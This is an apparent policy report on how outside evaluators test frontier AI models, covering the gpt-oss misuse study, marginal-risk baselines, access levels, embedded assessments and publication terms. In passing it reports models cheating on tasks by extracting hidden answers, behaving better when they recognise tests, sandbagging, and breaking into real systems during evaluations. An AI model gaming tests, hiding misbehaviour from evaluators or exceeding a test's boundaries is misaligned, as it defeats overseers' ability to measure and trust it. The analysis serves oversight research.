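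OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and did not give the rival models the same tools. The rivals' scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them, and the true advantage of gpt-oss was probably smaller than it appears in the table. This flaw made OpenAI's conclusion more cautious, but it also means that the study did not measure how dangerous the existing open models already were.

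Benchmark scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, pointed out that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and is much slower and more expensive to run than gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end graphics processor. He was unsure whether this difference mattered to malicious users. He also thought at least one of the published charts showed a potentially substantial jump. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use could affect marginal risk and that they did not count it.

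### What the reviewers could recommend

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, to comment on its method. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope if it concerned better elicitation of dangerous capabilities or additional evaluations, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and was feasible for OpenAI to carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also invited recommendations on ways to reduce the risk, but OpenAI removed that part.

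Each of these rules is understandable for a company preparing a launch, but together they exclude some of the most useful advice. The High threshold for biology is about how much a model helps novices. The most direct test of that is an uplift trial, in which researchers compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without. It would be hard to recruit participants, run a serious laboratory trial and analyse the results in 14 business days. Reviewers also had no place under the guidelines to recommend that OpenAI delay the release or publish only the smaller model.

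METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Its own count of what OpenAI did with them is as follows:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent | Urgent and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

METR reports that OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, one more than the total in METR's table. METR considered the sixth urgent recommendation partly addressed. All three reviewers together made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent.

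The review helped the study answer OpenAI's question better but did not change the question. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores, trained the biology model on more examples of faulty protocols, and added a troubleshooting test that used protocols nobody could find online.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for the threshold for calling a model High. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so a model's classification could depend largely on that test. The outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it gave a safety signal that the other tests did not, and ruled broader changes to the criteria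 out of scope for this release.

That may have been the right decision, and o3 also fell short of the experts on the new troubleshooting test. But an outsider cannot tell how many expert baselines a model would have to beat before OpenAI called it High. The company told METR that it relies on holistic judgement and has internal thresholds, which it did not share. It asked METR whether its reasons for the thresholds were clear, but not whether they were valid.

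METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing it. Some outsiders who were free to discuss those merits reached quite different conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biological tests. Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that people would later judge the model to have been High, but that releasing it would still make the world safer on balance. Mowshowitz thought the release was a serious mistake, mainly because other developers could train their own models on the output of gpt-oss and work out some of OpenAI's methods. The model card does not discuss that risk. Even a perfect answer to the question OpenAI gave its reviewers would not have settled this disagreement.

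### Which attacker

How dangerous a model is depends on who uses it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Most criminals have far less skill and money than this, which makes the study's reassuring result more convincing.

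A study that assumes the attacker has a limited budget leaves out anyone with greater resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that, perhaps with no bad intentions, does major retraining on gpt-oss and publishes the new weights. Someone who could never have done the retraining could then download the result, so the attacker's limited budget would give no protection. OpenAI treated this case as outside its threat model and did not ask METR to consider it.

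The study used the training methods OpenAI had in 2025, but an attacker can also wait for better ones, because the weights will still be available. If the price of computing halved every year, $5 million would buy as much computing three years after release as $40 million did at the start. An attack that was out of scope in 2025 because of its expense could then be within an ordinary attacker's budget by 2028.

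Many evaluations describe the attacker in even less detail. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about the attacker implicit or inconsistent. He proposes describing the attacker by six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money, and time horizon. OpenAI's description covers skill, infrastructure and money fairly well, but gives no time horizon.

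A study's answer can depend on which attacker it assumes. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. A test that considered only novices would not have raised that problem. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations, so "below High" refers to different attackers in different fields.

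### Comparing a release with what already exists

As with GPT-2, withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, so it makes sense to measure the marginal risk of a single release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models for this reason, and finds that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk, because a researcher can give two models the same test, while nobody can say with much confidence how likely a model is to contribute to an attack that has never happened.

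The comparison nevertheless depends on several assumptions about attackers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines companies' policies of relaxing safeguards when a competitor's model is as capable and less protected. It points out that overall misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by using the two together. The same conditions apply to publishing weights. An attacker who had never heard of Kimi K2 might well try gpt-oss, which comes from the maker of ChatGPT, and one who already used Kimi K2 might find gpt-oss better at part of the task.

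It also matters whether the existing model is open or hosted. OpenAI used a version of o3 that complied with harmful requests as an upper estimate of what attackers could get by tricking the public version. But people who misuse a hosted model risk losing their accounts. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare using the best closed models before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards. Releasing an open model that only matches a closed one removes that time.

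A baseline set by closed models can rise quickly. AISI found that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing the scrutiny of an open-weight release on how far the model is from the closed frontier, with simplified evaluation for models well below it. Under that rule, a jump at the frontier would reduce the scrutiny of an open model even though the model was as dangerous as before.

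#### How the baseline rises

A series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if every developer judges its own release correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 5% chance of completing some dangerous task without AI. Each new open-weight model raises that chance by 2 percentage points over the best one available, and developers regard anything under 3 points as acceptable. After *n* releases the chance, in per cent, is

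*r*ₙ = 5 + 2*n*.

After ten releases the chance has risen from 5% to 25%, although no release has broken the rule. A fixed limit of 15% would have stopped the sixth release, which raised the chance to 17%. If a new leading model appeared every two months, the ten releases would take less than two years.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report confidence intervals several points wide on some of their tests. With tests that imprecise, a developer would often find no significant difference between its model and the last one, and could truthfully report for ten releases in a row that the new model had added nothing measurable.

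With GPT-2 a single developer raised its own baseline, but here several developers raise it for each other and none controls the total. Each can say, often correctly, that a rival would soon publish something similar anyway. But if the rival follows the same rule, how far it may go depends on the baseline that the last release set. A release then has a larger effect than its own 2 points, because it also allows the next release to go further.

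*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two ways of measuring added risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the illustration, the tenth release adds 2 points against a post-AI baseline and brings the total to 20 against a pre-AI one. Both figures are correct, but developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

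Companies know about the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls it "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The paper objects to a fixed baseline because a developer who keeps to one may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. That would harm the developer, and perhaps the public as well if the careless competitors end up leading the field. This is a reason for developers to adopt a common limit, but it does not reduce the accumulated risk.

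OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss reached High, an absolute limit, as well as the marginal question of whether it would significantly advance open models. Mowshowitz called this the right rule for a company set on publishing weights, provided that OpenAI would have stopped the release if the answers had been different. Under a fixed absolute limit, releases can raise the baseline only so far before they have to stop. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or beyond even if no single release is a clear step up, so they want developers to consider absolute risk too.

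The absolute limit can be relaxed, however. Williams and colleagues quote a clause in the Preparedness Framework that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are worthwhile, but OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk would meaningfully increase, which is again a judgement about marginal risk.

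Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised the gpt-oss decision for relying on a shifting standard and on OpenAI's internal framework, without external oversight. It also noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Stricter rules at OpenAI would not have stopped them. Mowshowitz likewise concedes that one company's restraint achieves little if others will publish regardless, and that a rule against any increase would have to be a norm across the industry.

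### Which harms

OpenAI's study covered two fields, and its reviewers could raise only catastrophic risks. A model can do harm in many other ways, and developers' reports cover these unevenly. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked at 186 reports that developers published with their models and at 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A 0 meant the source reported no evaluation, and a 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

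Developers' release reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected their material. They found outside papers by searching for each subject, so those papers were likely to cover it, whereas they counted a developer's report even if it ignored the subject. The scores also measure detail, not quality. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what developers leave out than of how much better outsiders are at testing.

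The trends over time do not have this weakness, because inability does not explain why developers reported less on matters they had reported on before. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and reporting on bias also declined. Meta described its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they do not want to look bad. Sensitive content got the most attention, which interviewees said was partly because companies fear for their reputations and partly because it is easier to measure. Ten interviews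 are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives fit the pattern in the reports.

Outsiders can fill some of the gaps, since anyone with access to a model can test it for bias. But only the developer knows how much energy the training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Just 8% of release reports included anything on labour, and outside studies hardly covered it.

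Many developers do not examine catastrophic risks properly either, so time spent on those risks does not fully explain these omissions. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed standards for evaluating such models, and most met none. The gpt-oss study was thorough by comparison.

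#### Whose agenda it is

Kalkar and colleagues argue that focusing on catastrophe follows developers' agenda and neglects more common harms that people already experience. They worry that lawmakers are now adopting this agenda. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, involving at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Formally independent evaluators could then spend their time answering developers' questions, while a hospital or employer using the same model would learn little about whether it was safe for their purposes.

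The criticism is partly right, because developers do choose the categories, and a company has less to fear from testing whether its model can help build a weapon, which it expects to pass, than from a study of harms that are already happening. But many people outside the companies also worry about catastrophe, and focusing on it is not obviously good for business. A finding that a model was High could stop a release, while a poor score for bias would be unlikely to.

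Developers also have good reasons to give severe risks special treatment. The Frontier Model Forum reserves its members' safety frameworks for risks that AI makes substantially worse, that could cause harm on a very large scale, that have a credible path to that harm, and that could be sudden or irreversible. It says that many developers deal with other risks through their ordinary policies. This division is less convincing for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because ordinary policies usually depend on monitoring and correction after release. Developers can do neither once the weights are public, whether the risk is fraud or weapons.

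"Catastrophic" has no settled meaning. The Frontier Model Forum uses it to mean severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. The UK government's National Risk Register sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. Anthropic's draft bill set it far lower. A reviewer who may raise only matters relevant to catastrophic risk therefore has to guess which meaning the developer intends, or ask.

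### Why a narrow question can be the right one

A study that tried to cover every harm, attacker and future use would never finish. OpenAI was able to act on recommendations from its reviewers before launch because the rules limited them to changes the company could make in time. A fixed set of tests also lets outsiders compare one model with another, or this year's with last year's. The comparisons with o3 and Kimi K2 were possible only because OpenAI gave the models the same well-defined tasks. A broad discussion of whether a release is good for society would be difficult to repeat or check.

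Narrow questions are better at uncovering danger than at showing safety. If a study finds that a model helps novices with a known pathogen, the developer has found a serious problem, whatever else the study left out. A clean result leaves the other risks untested. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". One bad result may be enough to stop a release, but permission to publish the weights requires some answer on every important risk.

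The answers need not come from one study. A developer could commission a narrow test of biological risk, another of fraud and a third of what well-funded companies might do with the weights, and ask someone else to weigh the merits of release. But it cannot reasonably commission only the biological test and treat the other questions as answered. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record which elements they excluded and how this limits their conclusions. METR did much of this voluntarily for gpt-oss. It described the scope as "intentionally narrow" and listed several things it was not asked to judge, including the possibility that a start-up retrains the model and publishes the result.

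## How access and time limit what evaluators can find

An evaluator with the right question can still miss a danger if it can only send prompts to the finished model for a few days. In the earlier worked example, a study that caught 80% of dangerous models left about a 5% chance of danger after a clean result. If poor access cuts detection to 40%, and false alarms stay at 10%, the chance becomes

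P(danger | clean) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 14%.

Before anyone tested the model, the chance that it was dangerous was 20%, or odds of 4 to 1 against. The clean result raises those odds only to 6 to 1, so a release is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous model would be less than six times the benefit of a harmless one. With the better study, the limit was 18 times the benefit.

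Two restricted studies are less informative than one good study. Even if their misses were independent, two clean results would still leave a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, about twice the chance left by a clean result from one good study. In practice, the two studies would tend to miss the same models, because prompting alone cannot find an ability that appears only after fine-tuning.

### What each kind of access adds

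Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access in detail in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They call access to the model black-box if evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs, grey-box if they can see or change some of the internals, and white-box if they can see and change all of them.

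At a minimum, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers before release. This is enough to find dangerous behaviour that appears when someone asks for it, and some of the prompts that get around the model's safeguards, but it is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who tries 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. The evaluator also can't tell whether a model that declines a question has the knowledge to answer it.

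A developer can resolve that doubt by giving the evaluator a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse requests, often called "helpful-only", and by switching off the separate filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. The evaluator can then better judge what information the model can provide. Comparing this version with the ordinary one also shows how much the safeguards achieve, although that matters less for models with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

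Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The raw text can help an evaluator tell whether a bad answer came from ignorance, a refusal or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. It can also include statements that the model is probably being tested, which matter because models may behave better when they appear to recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the parts about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such parts. To run this experiment, the researchers had to be able to edit the reasoning as well as read it.

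With fine-tuning access, an evaluator can choose data and train the model further on it. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and a little more training may bring it back. Fine-tuning therefore gives a more reliable estimate of the most a model can do. Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box access, along with log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. With these, an evaluator could calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer directly instead of asking 3,000 times.

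White-box access covers everything a person could do with the weights. The evaluator can read and change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The evaluator can also search systematically for hidden behaviour using gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output. Anthropic used activations to study its model Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found signs that the model had recognised a test without writing this down at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition in the written reasoning. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Most of the evidence that these methods are valuable comes from models that were already open.

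Documents and staff can reveal things that testing the model cannot. A breakdown of the training data suggests which dangerous subjects the model has learned about. Full transcripts of the developer's own tests can show that a low score came from a badly run test. The people who built the system can explain unwritten assumptions. Developers vary a lot in how much of this they share. In one evaluation, METR received only a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

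Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, including versions without refusals and raw reasoning | Mostly minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds the developer's test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
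| 3 | Adds activations, gradients and custom training methods | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

They think Level 1 is the minimum for frontier models under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it closely. They also think frontier companies could already offer Level 2. By the same criteria, a developer should offer Level 3 if it will use a study to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

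### Attackers who have the weights

A test that uses only prompts imitates misuse of a hosted model fairly well, because most attackers will also have only prompts. Attackers who download an open-weight model get full white-box access on release day and keep it permanently. They can fine-tune the model, run it without any filters, and use it as often as they can afford. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model through a restricted interface is therefore simulating a weaker attacker than the real one, and a finding of no serious risk doesn't cover the attacks that releasing the weights makes possible.

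Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users can modify. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, recommends it wherever users can fine-tune. Evaluators also need the resources to use that access. The gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so an evaluator with a small fraction of that budget would be imitating a weaker attacker. The developer would have to lend computing power and engineers, or run the training itself under the evaluator's direction.

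An evaluator can also have an advantage over attackers, who will not have the developer's internal documents or be able to question its staff. An evaluator with the weights, the documents and enough time could find dangers before attackers do.

### How long evaluators get

Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Developers have often allowed much less. Outside evaluators had a week or less to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

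Evaluators with three weeks or less mostly rely on existing prompts and public benchmarks. They usually have no time to design new tests, build the tools a model needs to perform at its best, or repeat tests that failed. A broken test can produce much the same results as an incapable model, so an evaluator without time to debug is likely to underestimate the danger. Short deadlines also make other kinds of access less valuable, since a team with five days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents.

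Some open-weight releases leave outsiders very little time for testing. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening hosted access to the model. Anyone who began testing on the first day had seven working days before the weights came out, about a third of the time that the European code considers appropriate.

Longer tests require more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change during testing, so that the evaluator studies a different version from the one the developer releases. If the developer plans to release the weights openly, it should finalize the model before the main tests begin, because it cannot correct copies that people have downloaded.

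### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even fairly generous access may not produce a usable measurement. In June 2026 METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model from OpenAI. OpenAI let METR send prompts to the final version and to a version without safeguards. It also provided the raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the model as an agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

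METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cases.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
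|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it rests partly on the developer's own measurements.

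METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. But METR warned that a later model might appear to behave well only because it had become better at avoiding detection. It wrote that whether this has happened is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", and that ruling it out requires deep access to internal systems.

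### Embedded assessments

METR had already gone beyond testing finished models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on unpublished information such as how the companies used them. Embedded assessments go further and usually take place in the company's offices.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two assessments of this kind that took place before the larger promises of September 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

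The evaluators who visited OpenAI could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Being there let them ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved too limited.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised permanent access for outside evaluators. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. The pledge includes "training pipelines and processes" in their work, as well as completed models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access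 too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the idea, arguing that some severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to carry out its promise by giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace but kept the right to require some redactions. OpenAI named its four partners in November. The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five elements of future legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Such a law could make the arrangement harder for a company to abandon.

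Charnock and colleagues propose terms for such arrangements. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. They would get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. They would assess risk continuously, investigate further after serious incidents or major changes, and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt.

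These terms would remove many of the limits on the two pilots. But the paper's first three subjects are monitoring internal agents, restricting them, and checking whether models have the aims their developers intended. None of these covers what strangers could do with published weights, and neither pilot tested that. An embedded team could be very useful for studying it, because the team could fine-tune the model on the developer's own computers, read the internal misuse tests and begin months before the release decision. The developer would have to include this work in the team's scope.

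### Whether access produces evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to these promises. An evaluator may see everything and still not know what it means. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also do not usually make safety claims in a form that an outsider could confirm or refute.

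METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

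Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He is right about the authority, at least while the arrangement is voluntary. The bad publicity a company would attract by expelling its evaluators gives them some protection, but perhaps not enough when a valuable release is at stake. The access is still of some use, because until the company withdraws it, evaluators can report what they find.

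The lack of settled methods is a less serious problem for studying misuse of open weights than for studying loss of control, because researchers can already follow the approach OpenAI used for gpt-oss. The results still need interpretation, but outsiders studying this kind of misuse more often lack access, time and money than a method.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have trade secrets to protect. Log-probabilities can let an evaluator work out details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A leaked list of ways around a model's safeguards would also help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Anthropic cites both commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse as reasons for not publishing everything relevant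 to its safety work.

Tests can also do harm directly. On 4 August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests by two outside partners, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the test environment and left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations and notified those affected.

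Both tests used reduced safeguards, which evaluators need to measure what a model can really do. OpenAI called independent testing valuable and did not propose to end it. It said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access or reduced safeguards, and when a test must stop. This is sensible, provided OpenAI does not use stricter rules as a reason to give evaluators only the version with full safeguards.

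Several of these arguments are weaker when a developer plans to publish the weights. It has little reason to hide a model's design from evaluators if everyone will soon be able to inspect it. It may still want to protect its training data, methods and unreleased models. A leak of the weights during the study would also be serious if the study found a danger and the developer decided not to publish. Evaluators should therefore handle the weights as carefully as those of a closed model until the decision to publish is final.

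### Secure rooms, vetting and safe harbour

Other industries let outsiders examine confidential material under controlled conditions. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides lockable offices and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts examine source code on the owner's secured computers, and the owner logs each inspection. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI, such as company-managed devices, supervised rooms and limits on what evaluators can take away. Working on site can be safer than working remotely, because a remote evaluator needs login details that somebody could steal.

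Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical tools that may let evaluators study a model's internals remotely while protecting its data. Evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions like those at issue in the FrontierMath dispute. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that an arrangement must protect both sides. Google DeepMind announced a trial of this idea in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the trial as using cryptographically secure environments. Such tools are still awkward for large computations, so a locked room is probably more practical for a study that has to fine-tune a frontier model.

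Vetting evaluators and restricting where they work next can also protect a developer's secrets. Countries can reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join one of the developer's competitors. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move at once. The developer should have to give reasons for rejecting an evaluator, because it could otherwise use vetting to keep out the most demanding ones.

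Evaluators also need protection from losing their accounts or being sued. The terms of service for hosted models commonly forbid users to get around the safeguards, which misuse researchers try to do. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to close researchers' accounts (a technical safe harbour) or sue them (a legal one) if they test in good faith, avoid harming others and report their findings responsibly. Researchers need both kinds, because losing an account can end a study even without a lawsuit. The promise needs clear conditions, or criminals could claim to be doing research.

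Embedded evaluators face a different legal problem, because a court may later demand information they have learned. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that fears a similar order may show evaluators less. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract should require evaluators to tell the developer about such demands where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

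A safe harbour does not give anyone access to an unreleased model. It would be most useful in a staged release, when the hosted version is public but the weights are not. Researchers the developer had not chosen could then attack the model without fear of losing their accounts, and their findings could still stop the release of the weights if the developer had not already committed to a date.

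## Who decides what is published, and how to read a selective record

In the worked example, the chance of danger after a clean result is 5% only if the result would have been published whichever way it came out. That condition fails when the developer can block or edit the evaluator's report, because the developer has an interest in the outcome and can choose what readers see.

Selective publication misleads regulators, customers, other developers and researchers who might have objected to a release. It does not mislead the people who decide on the release, because the developer sees every result, unless someone inside the company also filters what reaches them. Outsiders can object to a hosted model after launch and still get something changed, but if the weights are open, an objection is only useful before the release.

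### Terms of publication

An evaluator normally signs a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids it to reveal confidential information it learns during the work. The developer often also asks for publication review, the right to read a report before it appears. Under the mildest terms, the developer gets a courtesy copy and can point out mistakes. A right of redaction lets it remove particular passages, usually ones that contain confidential information. A right of approval lets it block the whole report.

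A veto is less of a problem if the contract limits the reasons for using it. OpenAI's partners in the GPT-2 release needed written approval to publish, but OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. An unlimited veto can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator knows while writing that the developer could block the whole report over one harsh sentence.

Readers also need to know whether the evaluator may disclose that the study exists, and whether it may disclose that the developer removed something. An evaluator that may do both can make a veto public without revealing any secrets, so using the veto does some damage to the developer's reputation.

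### METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

METR attaches a note on its terms to many of its reports, so outsiders can follow how the terms have changed since 2025.

METR's early work for OpenAI required the company's approval. METR reviewed the method behind the gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI before publishing it (METR, 2025). METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed one passage comparing OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers the content of its drafts confidential.

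The cut was small but awkward, because METR had made the comparison while discussing its request for clear criteria for calling a model High, the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed. A reader of the post can't tell how the draft differed on this subject. The post appeared about eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights. Until then, the public account of which recommendations OpenAI had adopted came from OpenAI itself.

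METR's evaluation of GPT-5 went through a similar review. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A lawyer or security specialist can check a report for secrets, but a communications department also looks after the company's image, so its involvement makes it harder to believe that the review concerned only confidentiality.

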